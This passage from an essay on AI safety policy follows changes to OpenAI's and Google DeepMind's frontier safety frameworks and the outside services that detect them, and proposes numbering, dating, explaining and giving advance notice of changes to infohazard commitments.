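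*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent comparison of the two versions, describes the new one as better organised and more serious about the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it argues that the new version is not much of a commitment, because it does not say how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), this followed the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Announcing a rewrite in advance gives outsiders a chance to comment, but they have more reason to be suspicious when a company rewrites its thresholds just as its models reach them.

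Google DeepMind lists four dated versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024 to April 2026, and the framework has a section on past changes. Google DeepMind (2025) made its latest announcement, of version 3.1, by adding a passage to its September 2025 blog post about version 3.0, so anyone watching only for new posts would have missed it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which the company announced quietly, describes stricter commitments. The company raised its security standard for models that people might misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also began to assess some risks before a model reaches a critical level. Companies evidently announce some improvements quietly too, so a quiet change doesn't prove that a company has something to hide.

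### What independent trackers catch

Outsiders can track changes without relying on the companies' own archives. AGORA has a copy of *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, marked as defunct. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies and gives version numbers for three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so readers can see that it used Anthropic's version 2.2 and is out of date on that policy.

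ConductAtlas (2026) is an automated service that regularly saves companies' policy pages, calculates a hash of each text and describes any changes. Because an outsider holds the copies, a company could not secretly alter an old version. In July 2026 the service reported that the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a document about legal compliance, had lost a title line and gained the word "Loading...".

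Other alerts were more useful. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its rewrite, ConductAtlas detected that the company's safety page no longer featured the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. On 5 September, it detected that links to several reports on OpenAI's models had disappeared from the same page. OpenAI had also added a "Load more" button, so the links may only have been hidden behind it.

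Software like this detects almost every change but is much worse at identifying which ones matter. The May 2025 edit altered a single footnote, and a program that ranked edits by the number of sentences affected might have given it the same rank as a missing title. Greenblatt saw its importance because he understood how thieves use insiders, and he credited Anthropic's update page with making the change easy to see. A good tracker would use software to find edits and have people judge their importance.

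### What an infohazard commitment would need

A company could make its infohazard commitment easy to track by numbering the clauses. If clause 4.2 requires two officers to approve every paper on training methods, a reader can look for 4.2 in each new version and notice if it is gone. The company should not reuse an old number for a different rule.

Each version also needs an exact date. Conjecture's two published versions differ on the outside advisers. Both are dated only July 2022, so an outsider cannot tell which was in force on a particular day.

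The company should give a reason for every substantive edit, rather than just calling it a "comprehensive rewrite." If the full reason would reveal a secret, for example because the company tightened a rule after making a discovery in that area, it could publish a general reason and give the full one to its outside reviewer.

Finally, outsiders need notice before a company loosens a commitment. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of the RSP on or before the day it takes effect, so there may be no advance notice. California's law allows companies to explain a material change up to 30 days afterwards. Advance notice matters more for dangerous information than for most other subjects because publication is irreversible. If a company loosens its rule and publishes a training method the next day, a critic who later persuades it to restore the rule can't undo the publication.

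An imaginary changelog might look like this:

| Clause | Old rule | New rule | Effect | Reason | Published | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Two officers approve each paper on training methods | One officer approves | Looser on sharing | Reviews took six weeks on average | 1 March | 31 March |
| 5.1 | Yearly review of withheld findings | Review every six months | Stricter on secrecy | Advice from the outside reviewer | 1 March | 1 March |

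The company can tighten a rule at once but has to wait 30 days to loosen one. It might need an exception to the wait for emergencies, such as warning other developers about a weakness in a safeguard they all use. The outside reviewer should have to agree to any exception, because otherwise managers could claim an emergency whenever a rule was inconvenient.

### One document or two

A company could put its infohazard rules in its frontier safety policy or publish them separately. The safety policy already has readers and procedures. At Anthropic, for example, the board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Infohazard rules in the RSP would immediately have the same readers and procedures.

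Changes to infohazard rules would also be easier to miss if the rules were part of the RSP. If version 3.0 had loosened a clause on research papers, few people would have noticed during the argument about pausing. Anthropic might also cut the rules to a sentence, since it says it wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk.

Large companies already divide their commitments among several documents. Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose and said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach. Anyone tracking either company now has to watch at least two documents, and the company can move rules from one to the other.

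A separate infohazard document with its own version numbers is probably better, provided the safety policy refers to it. A clause in the safety policy could require the same approval for changes to either document and let staff report breaches of either through the same channel. The company could not then quietly abandon the infohazard document without also breaking or amending the safety policy.

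### Whether to penalise every loosening

Karnofsky objects to treating every loosening of a commitment as dishonourable. He wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to react this way. He wants readers to judge each change on its merits, because companies that fear criticism will keep bad rules or promise very little. He accepts that revising a policy should take some effort, and says this revision took about a year.

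The objection is serious for infohazard commitments because most companies have not made any. Suppose Company A's rule on training methods scores 4 for strictness for a year and 3 for the next, while Company B's scores 2 throughout. A tracker that listed only loosenings would show one for A and none for B, although A's rule was stricter the whole time. The tracker should therefore publish each rule's strictness score as well as the direction of any change, and save its harshest criticism for changes that a company hid, failed to explain or made just before the rule would have applied.

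Being too lenient with companies is also a problem, because one could promise a great deal, enjoy the praise and withdraw the promise when it became hard to keep. Averaged over two years, A would score 3.5 and B would score 2. But A's researchers might have found nothing worth hiding in the first year, and A might have loosened the rule the week after they first found something. In that case, A spent its year at level 4 without having to withhold anything. A tracker can rarely know this, but the outside reviewer could, and should report whether the company had to apply a rule before loosening it.
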